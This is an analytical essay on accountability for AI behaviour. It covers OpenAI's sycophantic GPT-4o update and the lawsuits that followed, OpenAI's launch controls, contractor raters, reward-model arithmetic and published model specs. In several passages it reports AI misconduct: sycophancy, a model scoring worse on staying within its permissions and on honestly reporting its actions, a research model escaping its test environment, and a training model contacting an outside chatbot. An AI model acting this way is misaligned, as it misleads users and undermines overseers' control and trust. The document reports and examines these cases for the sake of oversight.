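OpenAI says it had to choose between releasing an update that had scored well and holding it back because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers' unease should have counted for more if they rarely felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI gives no figures for this. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has an 18% chance of being bad if they also feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, and a 47% chance if they feel uneasy about only 10% of the good ones.

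The A/B results should then have changed these figures very little. Good results are reassuring only if a bad model would probably have done worse, and people tend to like a sycophantic model, at least for a while. Even an 18% chance seems high enough to justify waiting. The update was largely meant to improve the model's personality, so a week's delay would have done the company little harm, while a mistake would affect hundreds of millions of people.

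### Between the rule and the launch

It is hard to find anyone who clearly failed to do their job before the final decision. The Model Spec contained a sensible rule. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of the launch process. The evaluators ran the tests they had, and the testers reported their impressions. Whoever made the final decision considered all of this and went with the quantitative results.

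OpenAI seems to have had nobody whose job was to take each rule in the Model Spec and ask how the company would know if a new model broke it. Such a person would have noticed that the rule against sycophancy had no test. This gap fits Schiff and colleagues' description of work that nobody considers their own.

OpenAI admits that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so Thompson would not excuse the managers for failing to foresee this particular mix of changes.

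A bad rule is easier to deal with in one respect, because outsiders who get hold of the document can object to it, as people did with Meta's. A reader of the Model Spec in April 2025 would have found nothing wrong. People could discover the fault only by talking to the model, which the public could not do until OpenAI released it.

### What the post-mortem explains

OpenAI's first account left out most of this. It correctly stated that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but didn't mention the testers' doubts or the decision to override them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticized the account as "relatively thin", and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called its explanation "paper thin". Willison was delighted with the second account and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

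Engineers often leave names out of reports on mistakes because they expect people to be more candid if they won't be punished for it. OpenAI's second account likewise names no one and lists "OpenAI" as its author. Its key sentence reads "we decided to launch the model". Sam Altman, the chief executive, also wrote that "we missed the mark".

Omitting names is defensible, since naming a culprit would not have shown that the launch process lacked a test. But OpenAI, like xAI, could have said more without identifying anyone. It does not say whether one executive or a committee made the decision, whether the testers' manager agreed, or whether anyone had the authority to refuse. It also does not explain who set the weight of the thumbs-up signal, or why work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process when staff already knew about the risk.

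OpenAI explained one bad decision in enough detail for outsiders to criticize it, which goes beyond the ritual of taking responsibility that Thompson describes. But OpenAI chose which questions to answer, so its post-mortem falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it.

The second account also promised changes. OpenAI would:

- explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one;
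- block launches on the strength of testers' impressions even when the A/B test looked good;
- add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first account had also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

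Outsiders can check some of these promises easily. They can see whether OpenAI announces its updates, and Guo and Wolfe's later test of how well models follow the Model Spec is partial evidence that the company improved its evaluations. The second promise is the most important and the hardest to check, because the public may never hear about it if OpenAI holds a model back when testers feel uneasy, or if it overrules them and the model turns out well.

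A rule that "we" will explicitly approve behavior also leaves unclear who must give that approval. Meta's departments had explicitly approved its chatbot standards, but their approval did not prevent the problems with them.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

By the summer of 2025 people had begun to connect chatbots with much worse outcomes than bad literary advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements on sycophancy with what the company had done. It was prompted by the reporter Kashmir Hill's article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling".

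In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide on April 11, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in San Francisco. Adam had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns GPT-4o as it had existed since May 2024, including its general tendency to validate what users told it. If they are right, OpenAI fixed a sudden increase in sycophancy but left a lower level in place.

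The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the original launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement and compressed months of safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The post-mortem on the April update, by contrast, describes a missing test and attributes the decision to "we". The complaint also lists as defendants ten unnamed employees who it says took part in the decision to cut testing short. The Raines evidently believed that individuals had made the decision, but could not tell from outside the company who they were.

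In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to add allegations about the written rules. They alleged that OpenAI had once told its model to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told it instead not to change the subject or end the conversation. They also alleged that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care in risky situations.

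This part of the case is unusual because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, so anyone can compare the versions, but the reasons for the changes are harder to establish. The family sees them as a choice to keep people talking. A company could also sincerely decide that the model should stay in the conversation and encourage a suicidal person to get help, because someone who gets a flat refusal may feel abandoned. To decide between these explanations, a court would need to know why the drafters made the changes and what objections they heard. It would also need evidence that the new wording changed how engineers trained the model, because the April update shows how far a model can depart from the text.

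OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent. These claims, if true, may matter legally, but they do less to explain who was responsible for the model's design, since a company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people should expect some of them to be unhappy teenagers who ignore the terms.

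Seven more suits followed that November, all in California courts. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and in the other three the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. These plaintiffs, too, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too soon, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. By then, it also faced more than a dozen private suits.

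The families' claims are still allegations, and plaintiffs have good reason to describe a messy decision as a deliberate one. But a lawsuit can produce records that a company would never put in a blog post, as New Mexico's suit against Meta did. If the families' lawyers get OpenAI's launch records for May 2024, they may be able to identify some of the ten unnamed employees, or they may find that the decision was as diffuse as the one OpenAI described in 2025.

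### A launch that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This time a named person, OpenAI's head of safety systems Saachi Jain, explained the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026).

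*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was permitted to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful but becomes a problem when it persists with something nobody authorized.

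The outcome differed from April 2025 partly because OpenAI now had the right tests. In 2025 its launch process did not score models for sycophancy, so it could not compare the new GPT-4o with the old one on that fault. In 2026 it could compare two models on the faults that worried it, and a decline was hard to dismiss. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to treat problems including deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it now does so, at least when the scores are bad, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do in the harder case, when the scores are good and a few testers have doubts.

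Jain, the named spokeswoman, explained the decision, but the reports do not establish that she made it, or that she could have made it over the objections of Altman or the product teams. A company also has more reason to name someone when a decision makes it look careful, and OpenAI named no one for its bad decision in 2025. News of the decision Jain explained broke the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump under pressure over the misuse of their models, when industry leaders, including Altman, were calling for a slowdown.

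Still, a named official is easier to hold to account. Reporters can ask Jain next year whether the standard has changed, but they have nobody in particular to ask about the launch of the GPT-4o update.

The delay was short in the end, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Who can stop a launch now

At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's formal procedure for blocking a model dealt mostly with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was written to manage dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and excessive praise was not one of them. Under the framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

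OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a broader system. The company had tightened its requirements after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the new arrangements.

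A model now passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Between stages, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or postpone the release. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it must undergo alignment tests, which measure how well it does what its developers intend. Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay records of past programming work to see how the new model tends to behave.

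This gives OpenAI more chances and more grounds to stop a model than it had in April 2025. Some checks also happen earlier, so a bad model may fail them before a launch date makes everyone reluctant to reject it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* shows the benefit of the middle stage. It describes how employees using a model on long tasks ran into failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access.

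But there is less sign of a change in who makes the final decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage and that the board's safety committee oversees them, but neither role is a veto. The group does have the final say on a narrower matter, which is whether OpenAI should disclose a safety incident when staff disagree about it. Any employee can propose such a disclosure.

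People with the authority to stop something also need to be able to use it quickly. On September 20, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which solves the technical part of the delay, but someone still has to decide to give the instruction.

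Outsiders now also get a closer look at the process. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Independent assessors could help with the problem Vaughan found at NASA, where safety staff depended on the people they were checking. They will be most useful if they can see the cases in which someone objected and was overruled.

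OpenAI has also argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 Astra news broke, calls for structured arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation, but describes this standard as "an aspirational north star". Such documents could record who accepted a known risk and why, which the 2025 post-mortem did not.

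It is less clear how secure the testers' place in the company is. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

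## Contractors who rate model answers

Raters have a weaker position than the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update. Those testers knew the Model Spec well, and the people deciding on the launch at least heard their doubts. Raters mostly work for contractors, and some do not know whose model they are judging. The contractor pipeline runs from the AI company through vendors and subcontractors to these raters. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from leaked documents and from raters who lost their jobs.

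### Google, GlobalLogic and the Gemini raters

In 2023, workers at the outsourcing firms Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The same year, GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, began working on Google's AI products with a group called "super raters". GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search engine, Outlook Business reported in *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

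GlobalLogic hired some of the AI raters directly and others through staffing agencies. Direct hires earned about $28 to $32 an hour and agency workers $18 to $22, according to Particle News's summary of a Wired investigation. Many had advanced degrees. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) describes how they tested, edited and rewrote answers for Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results.

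Until December 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Then GlobalLogic announced a change from Google, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. Under the new guidelines, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They should instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

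One contractor objected that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy" by passing the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. This is reasonable, because someone who knows no cardiology can still judge whether an answer about heart disease is readable. But it becomes a problem if Google combines judgments of style with judgments of accuracy.

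Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a cardiology question. One answer is correct, and the other is wrong but better written. Ten raters know some cardiology, and nine of them choose the correct answer. The other 90 can judge only the writing, and 60 of them prefer the wrong answer. Under the old rule, the 90 would skip the question, and the correct answer would win nine to one. Under the new rule, they vote, and the wrong answer wins 61 to 39.

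Google could avoid this by collecting separate scores for accuracy and writing, and using the raters' notes to discard accuracy scores from people who lacked the expertise. But the note is a poor replacement for skipping. Raters who skipped a task could be sure they wouldn't affect the result, but now they have to trust that somebody will read their notes.

Raters also had little time. Particle News mentions timers of about five minutes per task. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes a rater who felt pressure to work faster while working on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and searching for the text she was editing.

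Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. It gave the Guardian nearly the same answer in 2025. But if Google uses average scores to choose between two versions of Gemini, the raters indirectly help decide which version people get, even if no engineer trains a model on their scores. Google's statement may also be accurate about scores but leave out the rewriting that raters are paid to do. It is hard to see why a company would pay for rewritten answers only for measurement, since they are more useful as training examples.

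### Who answers for the timer?

Early in 2025, Levario, a task lead on one of the super-rater teams, circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a "social spaces" policy, and a complaint accused the company of illegally silencing workers, according to Fortune (2025). The Alphabet Workers Union said Google's parent company should make sure its vendors respect workers' rights.

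In August 2025, more than 200 Google AI raters lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Some called the cuts retaliation for organizing, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025), and at least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for employment and working conditions.

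This division is less clear than it sounds, because a working condition such as a five-minute timer also limits how carefully a rater can check a claim about chemotherapy. If an error gets through for lack of time, Google can say that the vendor is responsible for conditions, while the vendor can reply that it was meeting Google's deadline.

Google sets some terms for its vendors' workers. The skip rule came from Google, which also publishes *Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation*, a set of minimum expectations for suppliers whose workers review graphic, violent or sexual material. Google could also set a minimum time for judging a medical answer.

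### Project Lily

OpenAI's raters came to public attention in September 2026, when the reporter Joseph Cox obtained internal documents about a program called Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, revealed that hundreds of contractors were reading and rating real ChatGPT conversations. According to one of the documents, some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed for a follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), worked for Mercor, a company that finds professionals to produce training data.

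A Project Lily rater picks a task from a dashboard, then works through three stages:

1. Read what the user wrote, which may be a whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, but it sometimes includes a summary of what the user has done with ChatGPT before and where in the world they may live.
2. Summarize what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique several answers.

The second stage could help an investigator if OpenAI keeps the summaries. If a rater preferred a strange answer, the summary would show whether they had misunderstood the question.

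One instruction guide says an excellent answer should be helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters also check that answers are not too sycophantic and that ChatGPT does not present itself as human. Under the guide, they reward warmth and penalize flattery, but the word "appropriately" leaves them to decide whether calling a novelist's work "a promising start" is warmth or flattery.

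Under the guide, raters are to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise "potential safety concerns". OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before raters see a conversation, but acknowledged that it sometimes misses details. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, so they evidently did not expect a person to read it. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). By that reasoning, OpenAI could not leave this duty to a vendor.

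The escalation rule deals with problems in a user's conversation. A rater may instead think the guide itself rewards the wrong answers, and "safety concerns" may not cover an objection to the word "warm".

### Raters who used AI

OpenAI's projects use a second group of contractors to review the first group's work. Among other things, these reviewers check whether raters used AI, which the rules forbid. Signs include repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers must not use AI detection software, because it is "not reliable", or tell raters why they suspect them, because that would make cheating easier to hide.

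Several contractors lost their work this way. One admitted to Cox that they had used AI because they "needed a little boost", and shared a termination letter that referred to the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said it removes people as soon as it confirms they have used AI.

The ban makes sense because if a rater copies a chatbot's opinion, OpenAI will record it as a human judgment, which will mislead anyone who later investigates where the model's habits came from. Keeping the evidence secret is harder to defend, since an honest rater who types quickly and likes dashes cannot answer a suspicion without knowing what it is based on. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o launch at length without naming anyone who faced consequences, whereas a rater may be dismissed with little chance to respond.

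### First impressions at Microsoft

Raters who work on Microsoft's Copilot chatbot judge edited photos. They see the user's request, the original picture and two edited versions, and choose the better one. They consider whether the edit follows the instructions, leaves the rest of the picture alone and has visible flaws, along with its overall quality, according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026). Prolific hires at least some of these raters.

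Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that the instructions tell raters to "trust your intuition" and, when in doubt, to "go with your first impression". That is sensible advice for judging blurry edges, but many of the requests are sexual. Raters may have to decide which of two edits enlarged a woman's breasts as requested, and some of the photos seem to show real people who never agreed to being edited this way.

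Microsoft pays the contractors to judge quality rather than to report offensive material. After seeing eight photos taken up women's skirts, one contractor asked superiors to add a way to flag unsafe content. Another asked "who is deciding" that Copilot should make such images. Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms describe, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct, which does not answer the contractor's question.

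Perhaps nobody decided to reward the model for sexualizing strangers. If only one of two edits shortens a skirt as the user asked, the criterion about following instructions favors that edit, so a company can reward this behavior without anyone writing a rule that calls for it. xAI had at least asked its raters to sign a waiver before giving them such material.

### How a preference becomes a reward

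Raters can judge only a tiny share of the answers that a model produces in training. Engineers therefore often use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and rises toward 100% as A's score rises further above the other.

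Suppose raters compare two replies to the novelist with the dull first chapter. Reply A is warm and calls the chapter "gripping", while reply B says politely that not much happens. If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model fits their choices best when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which means A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In a standard version of this method, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot first gave each reply half the time. If β is 1, it ends up giving the warm reply 70% of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 0.2, the odds become (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, so nearly 99% of the time it tells the novelist that the chapter is gripping, even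 though three in ten raters preferred the other reply.

The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. Raters who choose between two answers therefore cannot record that both are unacceptable. The Copilot contractor's request for a flag mattered because, without one, a rater could tell Microsoft which edit of an upskirt photo was better, but not that Copilot should have refused to make either.

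### Who chose the gap?

The raters made the comparisons behind the gap of 0.85, but other people can change that gap a great deal. The table shows how, using invented shares. Each of the last three rows starts from the 70% in the second row.

| What happens | Who decides it | Share choosing the warm reply | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters follow their own taste | Whoever recruits them | 40% | −0.41 |
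| Guidelines ask for warmth | The guidelines' author | 70% | 0.85 |
| Three raters vote, and the company keeps only the majority choice | Whoever designs the task | 78% | 1.29 |
| Pairs of raters must agree 80% of the time | The vendor | 89% | 2.06 |
| Engineers add an equal number of expert ratings, 30% of which favor the warm reply | Whoever weights the data | 50% | 0 |

Whoever wrote the guidelines has the clearest influence here, because one sentence reversed which reply won. The vendor's influence is easier to miss. When 70% of raters prefer the warm reply, two raters chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). To reach the vendor's target of 80% agreement, about 89% of them must make the same choice. Raters who want to keep their jobs will learn to choose what they expect others to choose. The warm reply's share then rises from 70% to about 89%, although nobody's opinion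 of the chapter has changed and the vendor may have wanted only consistent work.

The engineer who weights the data acts last and can undo everyone else's work. In the final row, the raters' preference for warmth disappears, even though all their ratings are still in the data. The engineer may not have been thinking about warmth, as when OpenAI's engineers added users' thumbs-up clicks.

A single rater has almost no influence. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. If one of 500 raters always chose the blunt reply to spite the majority, the gap would fall only from 0.847 to 0.841. About 29% of the raters would have to do this to bring it to zero. A conscientious rater who noticed that the guidelines rewarded flattery and ignored them would have just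 as little effect.

### What gets lost between the rater and the model

A company could store each rating with the rater's identity, the date and the version of the guidelines in force. An engineer could then trace a flattering answer back to the comparisons that made it more likely, although several features of the pipeline make this harder.

Subcontracting separates the people who rate a model's answers from the company that releases it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who found Mercor through an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles. Mercor had her install monitoring software, which showed it a good deal about how she worked. Its managers would describe the AI company only as "the client", so Katya did not know whose model she was shaping. If she had found a serious fault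 in the guidelines, she could not have taken it to the company that would release the model.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder for outsiders to get the missing information. Cox's sources asked for anonymity because they weren't allowed to talk to the press, so his reporting depended on workers breaking that rule.

The guidelines often have no named author either. Reporters traced the skip rule to Google, but not to a person who could explain what was supposed to happen to the notes. Meta's standards, which contractors also used, did come with a list of the departments that had approved them.

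Guidelines and projects also change quickly. The meaning of a low score for a cardiology answer changed within a week, when unqualified raters could no longer skip the question. Engineers who combine ratings from before and after the change need to know which are which. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and was later declared over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. People who come and go this fast may not notice that a rule has changed, and they will be hard to find for questions later.

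Even perfect records would not fully solve the problem of aggregation. The 70% in the example might describe a group in which every rater leans slightly toward warmth, or one in which seven out of ten always want warmth and the rest, all professional editors, never do. In the second case the company should probably listen to the editors. But the reward model learns the same gap of 0.85 either way, so the company could find the disagreement only in the individual ratings, if the vendor kept them.

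### Are raters to blame?

One worry is that raters will be blamed for failures they had little control over, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". There is little sign of this so far. Meta, xAI and OpenAI gave other explanations for their models' failures, and Google played down its raters' influence.

A company has reason not to blame its raters publicly. It would have to admit how much it relied on them and explain why it had asked people without medical training to judge medical answers in five minutes. Raters do lose their jobs for using AI and, according to former GlobalLogic workers, for complaining about their conditions, but neither is a penalty for what a model told a user. Vendors may blame raters privately for bad data, though the public would probably not hear about it.

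Raters have enough discretion to bear some responsibility. A Project Lily rater decides what "appropriately warm" means, and Microsoft explicitly asks its raters for their gut reactions. On Katya's first project, contractors wrote the ideal answers themselves. A rater who clicks at random or deliberately rewards bad answers is at fault, even if the effect on the model is tiny.

Raters choose which answer is better but have almost no say in the criteria. The Copilot contractors could choose between two sexual edits but could not reject the task's criteria. The Gemini raters lost one of their few ways to decline judgments they were not qualified to make. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Dr. Harbin, a former Gemini worker at GlobalLogic, had hoped to "create more ethical guidelines" for the technology. She compared the actual work to grading a high school paper plagiarized from the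 internet.

The rater who worked on the chemotherapy answers is a harder case because she understood the danger and kept working. For Thompson, her responsibility would depend largely on how freely she acted. She could have refused, but raters on such projects can lose their jobs without warning. Katya took her work while looking for housing and saving for the first and last months' rent. If the chemotherapy rater did pass a mistake, it would be fairer to begin with whoever assigned her the task and set the pace, though it would also be fair to ask her what she checked.

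Raters can be more effective when they object together, because one person's refusal cannot affect the data as a whole team's would. The GlobalLogic workers tried to organize, but their survey was about pay and conditions rather than the content of the guidelines. People who can be dismissed for complaining about pay and conditions are unlikely to risk objecting to the guidelines.

### When a model does the rating

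AI companies are starting to need raters for different work. 科技迷M reports that people in the industry had grown worried that chatbots trained on ratings learned to sound clever but remained too unreliable for much practical use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on similar tests for other kinds of work, paying professionals to specify exactly what a good answer must contain.

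On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

Written criteria provide a better record than clicks do. For the novelist's chapter, a professional editor might write, "The answer identifies the slow opening," or, "The answer encourages the writer to continue." An investigator can read these criteria and see which one rewarded flattery. The editor also has far more influence than an ordinary rater, and so more to answer for, provided that somebody records who wrote each criterion.

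A model can then apply the criteria to as many answers as the company likes. Models can also learn to imitate raters directly. Particle News reported that internal documents showed an effort to automate the rating work at GlobalLogic using data from its human raters, who feared they were training their own replacements.

An AI rater is in some ways easier to investigate than a contractor. Engineers can save its exact instructions, run it again on the same answer, and change one criterion to see whether the score changes. They can't repeat these tests with a contractor who left a year ago and had five minutes for each task.

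However, a model that learned from human raters may also have learned their mistakes. If people without expertise preferred well-written medical answers to correct ones, the AI rater may do the same after those people have left, and that preference will not appear in its instructions. A single AI rater can also make the same error on every answer it scores, whereas the errors of 500 people partly cancel out. Contractors also sometimes object to what a model produces. The public knows about Copilot's sexual images partly because contractors complained about them on a message board and someone showed the messages to a reporter.

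People still have to write the AI rater's instructions. OpenAI's grading model, for example, had notes that helped it apply the Model Spec. Whoever writes such notes does the job once done by whoever wrote the rater guidelines, but without human raters who can ask what "appropriately warm" means.

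## Published behavior documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders mostly see rater guidelines when somebody leaks them, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish the broader rules behind the guidelines in long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

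OpenAI intends the Spec mainly for people, including its own employees, users and policymakers. It wants rules definite enough that one reader could use them to answer a realistic question and another could check whether the answer complied. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, and warns in the preface that it may read differently than people expect. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that over 84 pages, the company tries to instill its values by discussing the reasons for them with the model.

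In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) said this echoed Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thought that, if anything, the contrast had widened, because OpenAI's values are still rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character. His view deserves more weight because he had compared the old and new texts.

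It is easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked good judgment. But if a company explains its reasons, critics can dispute them.

### Who writes, approves and revises them

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Dozens of employees | Two lead authors, three other named people, "several Claude models" and many others |
| Who must approve a change | "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" | Not stated in the preface or credits |
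| Whose comments the company seeks | Any employee, and the public | Colleagues and external reviewers |
| Record of revisions | Dated versions, a changelog and summaries | Dated editions |
| Models covered | Those in ChatGPT and those that developers build on | "Mainline, general-access" Claude models |

Each company owns the document it publishes, but neither OpenAI's account of its process nor Anthropic's credits name an individual owner who can settle disputes about the text.

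Anthropic is more exact about who wrote what. The January 2026 edition, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), lists its authors on the first page. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections and did much of the revising. Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky contributed significantly to the content. Anthropic thanks 15 outside reviewers by name, including two Catholic clergymen. The reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result, and readers can't tell which of their suggestions Anthropic took.

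The credit to Claude models is unusual. Porter and colleagues hold that a model cannot be responsible for what it contributes. If they are right, the person to ask about a sentence Claude suggested is whoever decided to keep it.

OpenAI defends its larger group by arguing that no one person can keep all the behaviors, the training and the consequences in mind. It also reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to disagree about it. This implies that they sometimes can't, and that somebody has to decide those cases.

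OpenAI keeps a better public log of revisions than Anthropic. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), it said it would track changes on the Spec's own site instead of writing a blog post about each one. It also summarized four updates in its *Model Release Notes* between September 2025 and August 2026. On October 27, 2025, for example, it extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. The Raine family had sued OpenAI two months earlier, but readers can't tell from the log whether the lawsuit prompted the change.

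These summaries are short, and the October 2026 rewrite moved and reworded many passages. To find out what was really new, Mowshowitz had a document made that compared the versions line by line.

The dates on Anthropic's published editions may not match when it began using the text to train its models. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, which it had apparently learned in training. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document to train Claude. Anthropic did not publish the full constitution until January 2026, so for a time people were using a model trained on a document they had no official way to read.

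### One change at each company

In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that models taking actions, such as editing files or sending email, should control their side effects. They should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible methods.

Every rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level rule, but a user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction.

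On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved the rule about side effects down three levels, from the root level to the user level. The changelog entry, which Mowshowitz quotes, reads: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle."

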